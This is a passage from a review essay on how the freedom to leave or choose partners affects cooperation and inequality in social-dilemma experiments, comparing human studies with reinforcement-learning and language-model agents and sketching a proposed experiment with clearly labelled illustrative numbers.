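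Moving seems to be a poor substitute for cutting links. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, letting people move on a grid had no noticeable effect on how much they cooperated. Clusters of cooperators formed, but broke up within a few rounds because the people at the edges would no longer put up with being cheated. A person who moves to escape a bad partner may also lose good ones, whom they could keep by cutting a single link.

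### What a leaver gets instead

People have little reason to leave if leaving pays no more than the worst they can expect by staying. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) studied such a case with 144 students at the University of Brescia, who played in groups of six that changed every round. Each student could pay 10 units to give the other five 4 units each, so each gained 10 if all six paid.

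After ten rounds in which cooperation declined, some students got the option of sitting out for 0 units. A defector earned 4 units for every other member who paid, so it never earned less than 0 by playing. A selfish student therefore had no reason to sit out, and students did so only about 1% of the time. In other versions, anyone who didn't pay was fined 5 units, or anyone who did got a bonus of 5:

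| Rule | Paid when everyone had to play | Paid among those who chose to play | Sat out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine or bonus | 15% | 21% | 1% |
| Fine of 5 for not paying | 55% | 45% | 15% |
| Bonus of 5 for paying | 32% | 49% | 2% |

Without a fine or bonus, the small increase in cooperation wasn't statistically significant. With the fine, a defector lost money if fewer than two of the others paid, so sitting out became attractive. The students who had cooperated least in the opening rounds sat out most, so exit mainly helped free riders avoid the fine. Counting everyone, only about 38% of choices were now cooperative, and the average gain over ten rounds fell from 33 units to 15.

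With the bonus, cooperation was higher when students could sit out, although almost nobody did. Bravo and Squazzoni think combining a reward with a free choice led students to expect better behaviour from one another. But each condition had only one session, with 24 students who influenced one another's behaviour, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Bravo and Squazzoni had expected exit to help even without a fine or bonus, partly because of projection, Orbell and Dawes's idea that people judge others by themselves. Take the game from the beginning, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an outside option worth 2. Suppose that people who mean to cooperate think 75% of others will too, while those who mean to defect think only 20% of others will cooperate. They expect to earn

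cooperator: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25

defector: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

When people expect others to act as they would, cooperators can be drawn into the game and defectors kept out, even if they know nothing about their partners. If both groups had the same expectations, wary cooperators would be the first to stay out. Bravo and Squazzoni cite earlier research in which people who meant to cooperate were indeed more willing to enter the game than people who meant to defect.

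Projection can't keep defectors out if the outside option is no better than mutual defection. If staying out earned 1 point in this example, a defector would lose nothing by playing, even if it expected no cooperation. The same was true in Brescia. The students there had also just watched cooperation decline for ten rounds, so even the cooperative ones had reason to doubt that others were like them.

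People used the outside option much more in Hauk and Nagel's experiment, where it paid one point more than mutual defection. Even such a small difference may strongly affect whether people leave, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

### Competing to look generous

When people can choose their partners, candidates may change their behaviour before anyone chooses. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes an experiment by Barclay and Willer (2007) in which paired adults each decided how much to donate, from 0 to 10 dollars. One member of each pair then played with a third person, and in two conditions that member was selected at random.

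In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people donated more when a third person could choose between them than when that person only observed their donations. People who are being watched already have a reason to look generous, but competing with a rival also gives them a reason to look more generous than the rival. The same kind of competition to be chosen led to longer tails in Noë and Hammerstein's birds.

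This competition should go further when being chosen is worth more. Suppose two people who donate the same amount are equally likely to be chosen, and donating one dollar more guarantees being chosen. The extra dollar raises the chance from 50% to 100%, so it is worth spending only if being chosen is worth more than $2. If being chosen is worth $6, for example, the extra dollar brings in $3 on average.

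*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* didn't find the same effect as Barclay and Willer's experiment. Bystanders could spend money to intervene in other people's interactions, but they didn't spend significantly more when this could get them chosen than when others could only see what they did. This may be because being chosen was less certain to benefit them. In Barclay and Willer's experiment, the chosen person went on to a game with new money in it, while the chosen bystanders went on to a trust game, in which the other person could send them nothing.

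Bystanders who punish may also be less attractive as partners. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) reviews studies in which people saw how punitive several potential partners were. Participants were less likely to choose punitive partners for the role of receiving money in a game, although some studies found that they preferred punishers for the role of giving it. People also judged those who punished less favourably than those who rewarded, which makes generosity a safer way to compete for partners.

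Competition can affect what people say as well as what they give. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes an experiment that alternated public goods games with rounds of gossip. People cooperated more when others could select them, and cooperators sent more honest messages than defectors. It is unclear how general the effect is. According to *Kill them with kindness*, much of the evidence on competitive generosity comes from men, and the results for women are less consistent.

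### Moving to a group that can punish

People who avoid punitive partners may still want to belong to a group that punishes free riders. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in a 2006 experiment in which 84 people, in populations of 12, played for 30 rounds and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted the experiment for language models, keeping the payoffs and the choice between groups.

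*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment as closely as possible with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories.

| | Original experiment | Range across seven laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Chose sanctions in the first round | 37% | 53–69% |
| Chose sanctions in the last round | 93% | 64–97% |
| Last-round contribution with sanctions | 19.3 | 10.7–19.8 |
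| Last-round contribution without sanctions | 3.2 | 1.3–3.4 |
| Last-round earnings with sanctions | 51.4 | 42.6–50.6 |
| Last-round earnings without sanctions | 41.9 | 40.8–42.0 |

In five of the seven laboratories, the replication met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance, and the results in Oxford and Warsaw were in the same direction. The biggest difference from the original study was in people's first choices. In every laboratory, more than half of the people chose the group with sanctions at the start, before they had seen which group earned more. People in that group earned less than those in the other group for the first few rounds. After round 5 they generally earned more, although in Valencia this took until after round 10.

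In Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, free riders spoiled the groups that cooperators had founded. Free riders could also move into the group with sanctions, but its members could punish them. Suppose that all 12 people are in this group and 11 of them contribute everything. By contributing nothing, the twelfth keeps 20 tokens but loses 20 × 1.6/12, or about 2.7, so they gain about 17.3. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from its target, so six tokens are enough to remove the gain. About a fifth of the high contributors punished others, and two of them could remove the gain by spending three tokens each.

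Punishment could use up most of what cooperation produced. In the last round, people in the Oxford group with sanctions contributed 14.4 tokens on average. They would have earned about 48.6 tokens (40 + 0.6 × 14.4) if nobody had punished, but they earned 42.6. This reduced their advantage over the other group from about 7 tokens to 1. In Zurich, people contributed almost the maximum, and punishments cost less than 2 tokens per person.

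Because everyone could move, the experiment shows which kind of group people come to prefer, but not whether the freedom to move raised cooperation. Lo Iacono and colleagues also point out that their result may not hold in other cultures or if punishment were more expensive.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

A cooperation rate usually leaves out games that never took place. In Seoul, people cooperated in 60% of their choices in the low-cost sessions, but they had fewer partners than would have been best. They earned about 176 points a round on average. Everyone would have earned 60 if they had all defected with the best number of partners for defectors, and 394 if they had all cooperated with ten partners each. The players achieved about 35% of the possible improvement, or (176 − 60)/(394 − 60). In the high-cost sessions, the figure was about 43%.

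How cooperation is counted matters most when both people must consent to play. Hauk and Nagel counted all possible games and found that requiring consent reduced total cooperation, while Sohn and colleagues counted only the games people played and found a high cooperation rate under the same requirement. Sohn's participants in Seoul also had at least 34 potential partners, compared with six in Hauk and Nagel's experiment, so someone who refused a defector had many others to turn to. Requiring consent probably reduces cooperation less in a large population.

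The experiments also differed in what people knew about one another. In Seoul, people saw how each recent partner had treated them over the last three rounds, but not how that partner had treated others. Cooperation still rose, so public reputations aren't necessary when people can keep the good partners they find. By contrast, Barclay and Willer's donors could compete for a stranger only because the stranger saw what they gave. *Know Thy Neighbor* concludes that information can hurt cooperation in networks where people change partners if they have to pay for it.

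An experiment that makes it expensive to switch partners may get a different result from one that makes it expensive to have many at once, even though both make people more selective. In the Seoul experiment, a more expensive partner had to be more cooperative to be worth having, and cooperation was higher in the sessions where partners cost more. Kobayashi instead varied the cost of moving between groups. A higher cost made it harder for both cooperators and free riders to leave, and cooperation was about the same at each cost.

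### How people treat partners who could leave

The experiments so far concern people's own freedom to leave, but their beliefs about a partner's freedom may matter too. Arai and colleagues asked 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan how easily the people around them could form new relationships, which is called relational mobility. Americans on average report more of it than Japanese people. The participants then played a trust game in which they could return another person's favour and punish a partner who didn't return theirs.

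In both countries, people who thought others could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. This makes sense if a generous partner is worth keeping and a punished one may leave. The experimenters also varied a cue about whether participants could switch partners in the game. Participants noticed the cue, but their behaviour depended on how they saw relationships in their everyday lives.

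People may therefore bring different expectations about leaving into experiments with identical rules, and a few rounds in a laboratory may not be enough to change them. The finding is a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign how easy or difficult people's friendships have been over their lives. People who trust others more might both reciprocate more and see more opportunities to meet new partners. But the finding is consistent with people being more willing to punish partners who they think have nowhere else to go.

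## What happens to weaker partners when people can choose

Among equals, people mostly avoid partners who have treated them badly. When people differ in wealth or skill, they may also avoid someone who has always cooperated. Stronger people can make a weaker person worse off by choosing each other, by no longer contributing to something the weaker person needs, or by staying but offering worse terms. All three increase inequality, so a rise alone doesn't show which one caused it.

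### Choosing between unequal partners

In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (2023), Stallen, Snijder and colleagues had 336 people play a two-person public goods game for 24 rounds, in groups of eight. Each person received either 75 or 25 units per round. The program multiplied each person's contribution by 1.7 or 1.3, depending on that person's productivity, and split the result equally between the two partners. It assigned units and productivity at random, and each group had two people with each combination of the two.

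| Type | Units per round | Productivity | Value to the partner if they contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and productive | 75 | 1.7 | 63.75 |
| Rich and unproductive | 75 | 1.3 | 48.75 |
| Poor and productive | 25 | 1.7 | 21.25 |
| Poor and unproductive | 25 | 1.3 | 16.25 |

People always lost something by contributing, since even the most productive got back only 0.85 for each unit. But a partner's wealth and productivity could matter more than how cooperative they were. A rich, productive partner who contributed just over a quarter of their units was worth more than a poor, unproductive one who contributed everything.

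In half of the groups, the program rotated partners so that everyone played six rounds with each type. In the other half, people ranked the four types before every round. The program gave them their first choice if somebody of that type also wanted a partner of their type, and otherwise went down the list. People chose between types and couldn't look up anyone's past contributions, so a poor person couldn't show potential partners that they had cooperated before.

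The rich, productive type got 65% of all first choices. People of this type played with each other in 73% of rounds, and these pairs lasted 9.7 rounds on average, compared with 1.4 for pairs that combined a rich, productive person with a poor, unproductive one. The poor, unproductive people played with each other in 67% of rounds, although they ranked their own type first in only 17%. They failed to get their first choice in 75% of rounds. Most of them were together because nobody else wanted them, though anyone who saw only the final pairs might have concluded that people prefer partners like themselves.

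The strongest people had good reason to avoid the weakest. If everyone contributed everything, two rich, productive partners would each earn 127.5 units per round. If one of them instead had a poor, unproductive partner, they would earn only 80, which is 5 more than by keeping all 75 of their units. The weaker partner would also earn 80, but only 32.5 if paired with someone of their own type.

### Pairing and cooperation both widened the gap

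People contributed 71% of their units when their partner was rich and productive, but 51% when their partner was poor and unproductive. Most partners of the weakest people were equally weak, so the low figure mainly reflects how the weakest people treated each other rather than worse terms from stronger people. People who got the type of partner they most wanted contributed about 14 percentage points more than those who didn't, and the weakest people rarely got theirs. Each group had only two people of each type, so anyone who paired with their own type always had the same partner, which gave the strongest pairs more time to build trust.

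We can calculate the effect of pairing separately from the effect of unequal contributions. If everyone played with their own type and contributed everything, the rich, productive people would receive 127.5 of every 300 units that the public goods returned, or 42.5%. No other pairing would give them more if everyone contributed the same percentage.

| | Share of the rich and productive | Share of the poor and unproductive |
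|---|---|---|
| Units at the start of each round | 38% | 12% |
| Returns with rotating partners | 34% | 20% |
| Returns if everyone played with their own type and contributed everything | 42.5% | 11% |
| Returns with partner choice | 52% | 9% |

With partner choice, the strongest people received 52%. Pairing can't account for the last 9 or so percentage points, which must come from differences in how much people contributed. The weakest people therefore lost out mainly because others passed them over, but also because the pairs they ended up in cooperated less.

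The game didn't let weak people offer a stronger partner more than half. In *Evidence of Human Adaptations for Cooperative Partner Choice in a Biological Market*, Eisenbruch notes that biological market theory predicts that partners will divide gains according to each side's value as a partner. But negotiating shares freely would hardly have helped the weakest people here. The strongest and weakest types could produce 160 units together. The stronger partner could get 127.5 with someone of their own type, which leaves at most 32.5 for the weaker one, the same as they could get with another weak partner. Because the game required equal shares, mixed pairs were very good for the weak but unattractive to the strong, who avoided them instead of demanding a larger share.

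The stakes were small. The strongest people gained 327 units from partner choice over the whole game, worth about 13 euro cents. Stallen and colleagues cite other research in which larger stakes often made little difference. The separation into types was also clearer in the 16 groups from Leiden University than in the five recruited through the online platform Prolific.

### A fair partner or a rich one

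People may treat weak partners better when they can see how those partners behave. The Conversation's *Does it really pay to be generous?* describes an experiment with 788 people recruited online, which Raihani and Barclay published in 2016. Some participants, called dictators, divided money between themselves and a receiver, who had to accept the split. Rich dictators had five times as much to divide as poor ones. Receivers saw how two dictators had treated others and chose one of them for a second game.

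Being fair helped poor dictators compete against rich, stingy ones. When wealth was stable, 57% of receivers chose a poor, fair dictator over a rich, stingy one, although they could expect almost 25% less money. When a dictator's wealth could change before the next game, more than 85% chose the poor, fair one. But if both dictators had been fair, receivers usually chose the rich one, especially when wealth was stable.

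This preference for fairness is common. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) report that in several studies, a majority or a large minority of people preferred partners who gave a larger share of what they had over partners who gave more money in total.

Raihani and Barclay's receivers seem more loyal to the poor than Stallen's participants, perhaps partly because they gave up less by choosing the weaker partner. They gave up about a quarter of their expected payoff. In Stallen's game, choosing the weakest partner over the strongest meant giving up about three quarters of the value of the partner's contribution, if both types contributed the same percentage. Nobody has shown that people would give up that much for fairness.

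The two experiments also differ in what a partner controls. A dictator decides how much to share, so willingness matters a great deal. In Stallen's game, the program shared the returns equally, which made a partner's resources more important. In *Multiple Reputations*, de La Trobe, Brown and Walasek (2024) tested this difference directly. Senders had 50 pence and decided how much to send to receivers whom the program described as low, medium or high in helpfulness and competence. In one version, the receiver got three times the amount sent and chose how much to return. Senders sent an average of 27.6 pence to the most helpful receivers and 13.6 to the least helpful. In another version, the money unlocked puzzles for the receiver to solve, and the two split the earnings equally. In that version, senders relied mainly on competence when deciding how much to send.

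Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2025), in *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation*, found a similar pattern when people chose partners after three-minute video conversations. Perceived warmth mattered more for a task with conflicting interests, and perceived competence mattered more when interests were aligned.

Low competence can count against a helpful person even when it shouldn't matter. In the version where receivers decided how much to return, competence had no effect on the sender's payoff. Yet among the most helpful receivers, senders sent about 7 pence less to those with low competence than to those with high competence.

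In Raihani and Barclay's experiment, the people choosing partners depended on those partners' generosity. The results show that a receiver may pass over a poor but fair partner, or give up money to have one, but not whether a strong person would make the same sacrifice for a weak partner who needed them.

### People leave over behaviour and choose partly by wealth

In Stallen's experiment, ranking the types determined both whom people left and whom they got. Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022) separated leaving a partner from getting a new one in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*. They put 1,080 people into 40 networks, where each person started with about four partners. In each of 19 rounds, people gave the same amount, between 0 and 50 units, to each of their partners. Every three rounds, they could drop one partner and propose to a new one, who could accept or refuse.

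Some networks began with equal wealth and others with unequal wealth. In half of them, the program doubled every gift. In the rest, a gift was worth more if the giver was richer, so a rich cooperator was a more valuable partner than a poor one.

People dropped partners mainly for giving too little. Among partners who gave the same amount, they were more likely to drop the richer ones. But when choosing new partners, they favoured both generosity and wealth, and the preference for wealth was about twice as strong in networks where wealth made a person's gifts more valuable. People in those networks also gave more to richer partners, apparently to keep them.

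When wealth made gifts more valuable, rich people lost fewer partners, but poor people lost about as many as when it didn't. Relationships therefore became concentrated among the rich.

Overall, 15.5% of participants ended up with no partners. The risk of isolation was highest in networks where wealth was both unequal and productive, and people who became isolated there had cooperated more than isolated people elsewhere. Melamed and colleagues conclude that poor people are pushed out of networks even though they cooperate more. But these comparisons are between kinds of network and adjust for each person's wealth, so they don't establish that the isolated people were the poorest.

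Poor people can also look less cooperative than they are. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021) describes experiments by Hackel and Zaki in which people tended to attribute good reputations to those who could give more only because of an arbitrary advantage. Others then relied on these reputations, which carried the original inequality into a new setting.

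Hiding wealth might reduce this problem. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, reanalysed a 2015 experiment by Nishi and colleagues with 1,462 people in changing networks. Cooperation was lower when people could see their neighbours' wealth, even when everyone had started with the same amount. The starting distribution mattered relatively little. But hiding wealth wouldn't help a weak partner whose low productivity soon becomes clear from what others earn.

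### When strong people don't need the group

Stronger people can leave weaker ones worse off by providing for themselves, even if they don't find a better partner. Suppose four households need protection from floods. A wall around all of them costs 40 units, or 10 each, while raising a single house costs 15. Two richer households doubt that the others will pay, so they each spend 15 to raise their own house. The other two would now have to pay 20 each for the wall or 15 each to raise their houses. If each has only 12 units, they can't afford either option, though they could have paid their original share of the wall. The group has then spent 30 units to protect two homes, when 40 would have protected all four.

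In a 2020 experiment that Stallen and colleagues cite, Gross, Veistola and colleagues let people solve a shared problem together or pay to solve it alone. The paper's title, *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, gives the main result. The harm in such a case comes from people withdrawing from cooperation, without anyone having to reject a weak partner or demand a larger share.

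Withdrawal can leave the weak further behind even if everyone loses the same amount. *More connection, less community* (2025) presents a model in which innovation benefits only highly skilled people and can reduce contributions to local public goods. When contributions fall, skilled and unskilled people lose the same amount. For example, if a skilled person had 100 units and an unskilled person had 40, and each lost 10, the ratio between them would rise from 2.5 to 3.

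What happens to weaker partners depends largely on whether a stronger person can solve the problem for themselves alone. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) had people play in pairs they couldn't leave. In one game, both players received a reward if their combined contributions reached a threshold. When one player was both richer and more productive, only that player contributed in a substantial proportion of pairs. The weaker player still got the reward, because neither player could obtain it privately.

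### Does higher total cooperation make up for the inequality?

Even if partner choice increases inequality, someone could argue that it's worth it if people cooperate more overall. Stallen's results give this argument limited support. Contributions fell over time when the program rotated partners but didn't clearly fall when people chose them. Total earnings weren't clearly different between the two conditions.

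Partner choice could raise total earnings in this game only by getting people to contribute more, because each contributed unit produced the same amount whoever the partner was. The pairing itself affected only who received that amount. Over 24 rounds, people would have averaged 1,200 units if nobody had contributed and 1,800 if everyone had contributed everything. They averaged about 1,564, achieving 61% of the possible gain. Earnings under the two ways of forming pairs differed by an estimated 36 units per person, or 6% of the possible gain, and this difference could have been due to chance.

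The strongest people gained 327 units each from partner choice, and the weakest lost 142 each. A strong person could have compensated a weak one and still been 185 units better off, but nothing in the game required this. If total earnings didn't change, people with only one advantage must have lost about 92 units each on average, and compensating both groups would have used up the strongest people's entire gain.

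*Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice* reports a clearer conflict in a later experiment with 500 people. Pairing unequal people with each other would reduce inequality but also lower total cooperation and earnings. Participants with nothing at stake tended to mix the types anyway, while those who would play in the resulting pairs preferred rules that benefited themselves. If a group votes on how freely its members can choose partners, the result may therefore depend on who has the most votes rather than on what is best for the group.

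The conflict may be smaller if weak people can keep a strong partner for a long time. Stallen and colleagues compared partner choice with partners who kept changing, which makes cooperation difficult for anyone. Wang and colleagues ran another game, similar to Stallen's, in which pairs stayed together for at least 20 rounds. When the richer player was also more productive, people contributed about 70% of their units, about as much as equal partners did. Both players contributed everything in 43.5% of rounds, and their final payoffs were less unequal than their starting amounts. Strong and weak people can evidently cooperate well, at least when neither can look for a better partner. The comparison with Stallen's 61% under partner choice is only suggestive, because the payoffs and participants were different.

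Preventing people from choosing their partners can also increase inequality. *The emergence of inequality in social groups* (Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao, 2018) reanalysed 33 experiments in which players faced the same payoffs. In 14 of 20 comparisons, earnings were more unequal in fixed networks than in networks where people could choose their partners. With another study added, this was true in 22 of 28. A likely reason is that defectors in fixed networks can keep exploiting cooperators who can't leave. The paper also found no systematic relationship between inequality and average earnings, which is evidence against the idea that groups usually have to become more unequal to earn more.

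Partner choice can therefore reduce inequality when partners are equal but increase it when they are not. Tsvetkova distinguishes how widely payoffs are spread from how closely they match people's cooperation. If defectors earn less because others avoid them, payoffs can be unequal and still reward cooperation. In Stallen's experiment, however, the program assigned wealth and productivity at random. A poor, unproductive person who contributed everything was still worth less to a partner than a rich, productive person who contributed a third.

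## How trained agents compare with people, and what would test the difference

Trained agents and people have seldom played the same game with the same freedom to leave. The closest match is between the Beijing students in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* and Leung and Turrini's Q-learning agents. Both groups played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either partner could leave.

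| | Students in Beijing | Leung and Turrini's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting on a cooperator, relative to the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection | 50% | 100% |
| What they knew about a new partner | Play was anonymous | Its last move, even against somebody else |
| Rounds | 65–80 | 20 per episode, 100,000 episodes |
| Chance that a willing pair had to separate | 1 in 6 per round | None |
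| Cost of leaving | None | None |
| Partner's consent to leaving | Not needed | Not needed |
| Next partner | Random | Random |
| Cooperation with a new partner every round | 32% | Defection took over |
| Cooperation when either could leave | 56% | About 80%, and 85% in longer runs |

The agents ended up cooperating more, although defection was more tempting in their game. One advantage they had was that chance never separated them. The earlier model of sorting can allow for this, because its prediction depends on the payoffs and on how long cooperative partnerships last. It predicts 82% cooperation for the students. For the agents, suppose that cooperative partnerships last 20 rounds on average, as long as an episode. If p is the share of cooperators among those looking for a partner, cooperators and defectors earn the same when

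60p/(19p + 1) = 4p + 1

The stable solution is p = 0.46, which makes cooperators 89% of the population. The agents came close to the prediction for them, but the students fell far short of theirs, partly because the students often stayed with partners who had defected.

The agents also had far more practice than the students, whose 60 analysed rounds are equivalent to three episodes. Mutual cooperation among the agents didn't overtake mutual defection until about round 400,000, whereas the students cooperated in more than half of their choices from the start. An agent that has learned nothing rates both moves equally, so it also cooperates half the time by chance. After 60 rounds, the agents and students might therefore have cooperated at similar rates but for different reasons.

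The results for agents and people are less comparable when partner choice doesn't require consent. Anastassacos and colleagues let one agent's choice be enough to form a pair, as Hauk and Nagel did with people. But the agents always had to play, while the cooperation rate for Hauk and Nagel's students excludes games that neither player wanted.

### Similar averages, different behaviour

Language models and people have also played nearly the same game on a network. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had groups of 16 people play 15 rounds. Cooperating cost 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. Fardnia and colleagues used the same ratio of cost to benefit with groups of eight language-model agents over 16 rounds. People ended at 57% cooperation when a program suggested random changes to their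 links. The language models averaged 65% under a neutral prompt, but some cooperated far more than others, so the average depends mainly on which models the experimenters include.

Two players can even have nearly the same average while responding to a change in opposite ways. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), some players kept the same partner and others got a new one each round:

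| | Same partner | Changing partners | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | 42% |
| Phi | 28.0% | 50.0% | 39% |

People cooperated much less when they wouldn't meet the partner again, while Phi cooperated more. Other models' behavior hardly changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma had the largest drop of any model, from 93% to 88%. A model whose cooperation depends so little on whether a partnership will continue may not respond to a threat to end it either.

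*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that a group of language models can cooperate about as much as a group of people without its members behaving like individual people. The models received the instructions written for human participants, including the statement that 20 seconds was plenty of time to choose, and were told that their neighbours were people.

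Players' learning is also limited by what they can observe. People in the Seoul experiment mostly defected in the last round, when they no longer needed to keep their partners. Leung and Turrini's agents couldn't have learned to do this, because they saw only a partner's previous move and not the round number, so if such agents keep cooperating to the end, that isn't evidence of loyalty.

A trained agent can also seem loyal because it is slow to relearn. If the experimenter removes the exit option after training and the agent's observations don't show this, it will keep cooperating until enough new rewards have changed its estimates. People who are told about the change can respond immediately. If they keep cooperating anyway, the reason might be habit, fairness or an expectation that the partner will cooperate too.

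### A trained agent that recommended partners to people

McKee and colleagues also used a trained agent, which they call a social planner, to improve cooperation among people. The agent observed who was linked to whom and who had just cooperated. After each round, it recommended links to make or break, and people could reject its advice. The researchers had trained it on simulated players fitted to data from people, with a reward that depended on the players' wealth and the quality of its recommendations.

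Groups started at about 70% cooperation on average. By round 15, they differed considerably:

| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Random recommendations produced 14 of the 18 percentage points that the separation rule gained over fixed links. People could reject any recommendation, so even random ones gave them some choice of partner.

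The trained planner treated defectors more leniently than the separation rule did. It nearly always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking links between two defectors. But when one player had cooperated and the other had defected, it recommended 58% of the possible new links and advised breaking only about half of the existing ones. It sent defectors the most recommendations to link with cooperators early on, averaging 1.4 per defector each round, compared with 0.9 in the last four rounds. Defectors typically ended up with a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators.

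One of these defectors with five cooperative neighbours earns 0.50 units a round, more than a cooperator with nine cooperative neighbours and one defector, who earns 9 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.40. If the defector started to cooperate, its earnings would drop to 0.25, and it would need more than ten cooperative neighbours to earn more than before. In the experiment, defectors' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators, yet cooperation rose. McKee and colleagues think that fairness and conformity probably contributed. Agents that learn only from their own points might have kept defecting.

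To check whether this treatment of defectors was what helped, McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 5% of the time in the first round, rising to 72% in the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the trained planner. Cooperation declined under another program that produced a similar number of links but ignored how people had behaved.

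The result is good evidence that people can cooperate without cutting defectors off. We can learn little from it about how an agent would use its own freedom to leave, because the planner wasn't a player and had nothing to gain by exploiting anyone.

### People choosing between human and AI partners

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three experiments with 975 people. In each round, one person, the selector, had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as it had decided to. Selectors could first ask both candidates a question. In mixed groups, half the candidates were people and half ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Everyone was anonymous and partners changed, so no candidate could build a personal reputation.

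In the first experiment, the AI candidates returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. Selectors who didn't know which were which chose the AI in 41% of rounds and a person in 45%. They could have identified the AI candidates by their longer messages but didn't learn to. They underestimated how much the AI would return and overestimated how much people would.

In one condition of the second experiment, icons showed who was human:

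| | Chose AI | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Last five rounds | 54% | 39% | 7% |

Selectors avoided the AI at first, even though they didn't expect it to return less. They then learned that it was more generous. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues report in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* that, by not making the best choice, selectors missed 3.9 points a round when identities were hidden and 2.7 when they were visible.

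In the third experiment, which lasted 18 rounds, selectors with hidden partners increasingly kept their points in the second half. Those who predicted returns less accurately were more likely to do so. People may therefore use an outside option even when good partners are available, because they can't tell which partners are good.

The human candidates had little reason to match the AI's generosity. A person who returned 11.4 points kept 18.6 if chosen, while one who returned 19.1 would keep only 10.9. To earn as much on average, the more generous person would have to be chosen about 75% of the time, up from the 44% seen in the first experiment. But selectors couldn't recognise individuals, so one person's generosity would mostly have improved the reputation of people in general. In the second experiment, people returned less in later rounds when identities were visible.

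The AI candidates couldn't have been responding to competition either, because they had no memory of other rounds and never saw their rivals' messages. Given the same instructions, all but one of the other models that Jiang and colleagues tested also returned more than people did. These models were generous when somebody else could refuse them. No one has yet used this game to test how they would treat a partner whom they could refuse and who had no alternative.

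### Giving the exit to only one agent

A more direct test would begin with pairs of reinforcement learners that can't leave each other. They would play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 until both cooperated in, say, 90% of rounds. Ueshima and colleagues' experiment suggests that many pairs might never reach that level. The experimenters could train agents with a retaliating partner first, or discard the pairs that failed, provided they then assigned the remaining pairs to groups at random.

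In the first group, only one agent would gain the option to leave for 2 points a round, and a partner it left would get 0. In the second, both agents could leave for 2 points, and in the third, neither could. All the agents would keep learning. Comparing the first group with the third would show the effect of adding an exit, and comparing the first with the second would show whether it matters that only one agent has it.

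Partners would also differ in strength and reliability. Playing with a weak partner would halve all payoffs. The program would make unreliable partners defect in one round out of five, whatever they had chosen. The agent would need to observe its partner's strength, because if it saw only the last move, as Leung and Turrini's agents did, it couldn't tell a weak cooperator from a strong one.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) is a precedent for varying moral type and physical strength separately. It combined four moral types with three levels of strength and recorded which partners language-model agents invited. Most types preferred partners who were fair or cared about everyone, and weak agents generally preferred strong ones. Selfish agents sometimes preferred weak partners, explaining that they wanted to monopolise resources later. But the experimenters assigned the moral types, so the results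 may show how a model portrays a selfish person rather than how it behaves by default.

### Invented results

Suppose that agents meet 100 partners of each type, and only the agents can leave. The departures in this table are invented. The points are what an agent earns by cooperating with a partner who doesn't retaliate.

| Partner | Agent's points per round | Departures under sorting | Departures under abandonment |
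|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and reliable | 3.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong but unreliable | 2.4 | 70 | 5 |
| Weak but reliable | 1.5 | 5 | 70 |
| Weak and unreliable | 1.2 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | | 150 | 150 |

Sorting and abandonment produce the same total number of departures. If reliable partners always cooperate and unreliable ones do so 80% of the time, the remaining partners cooperate 95% of the time under sorting and 90% under abandonment. An experimenter who saw only these averages would find little difference, even though 95 of the 100 weak, reliable partners keep their place under sorting, compared with 30 under abandonment.

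An agent that cooperates and cares only about points should leave a weak partner, reliable or not, because the outside option is worth 2 points. It should stay with a strong partner who is unreliable. If trained agents left unreliable partners regardless of strength, reward in the new game couldn't explain that choice, and the experimenters would have to look for a habit from earlier training.

Exploitation complicates this prediction. If a weak partner keeps cooperating while the agent defects in a fraction d of the rounds, the agent earns 1.5 + d points a round and the partner earns 1.5 × (1 − d). The agent earns more by staying than by leaving if it defects in more than half of the rounds, and the partner still earns more than the 0 it would get if the agent left. A selfish agent might therefore abandon weak partners who retaliate and exploit those who don't.

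Departures can't reveal exploitation, so the experimenters would also have to record each side's moves. These cooperation rates, for strong and reliable partners, are also invented:

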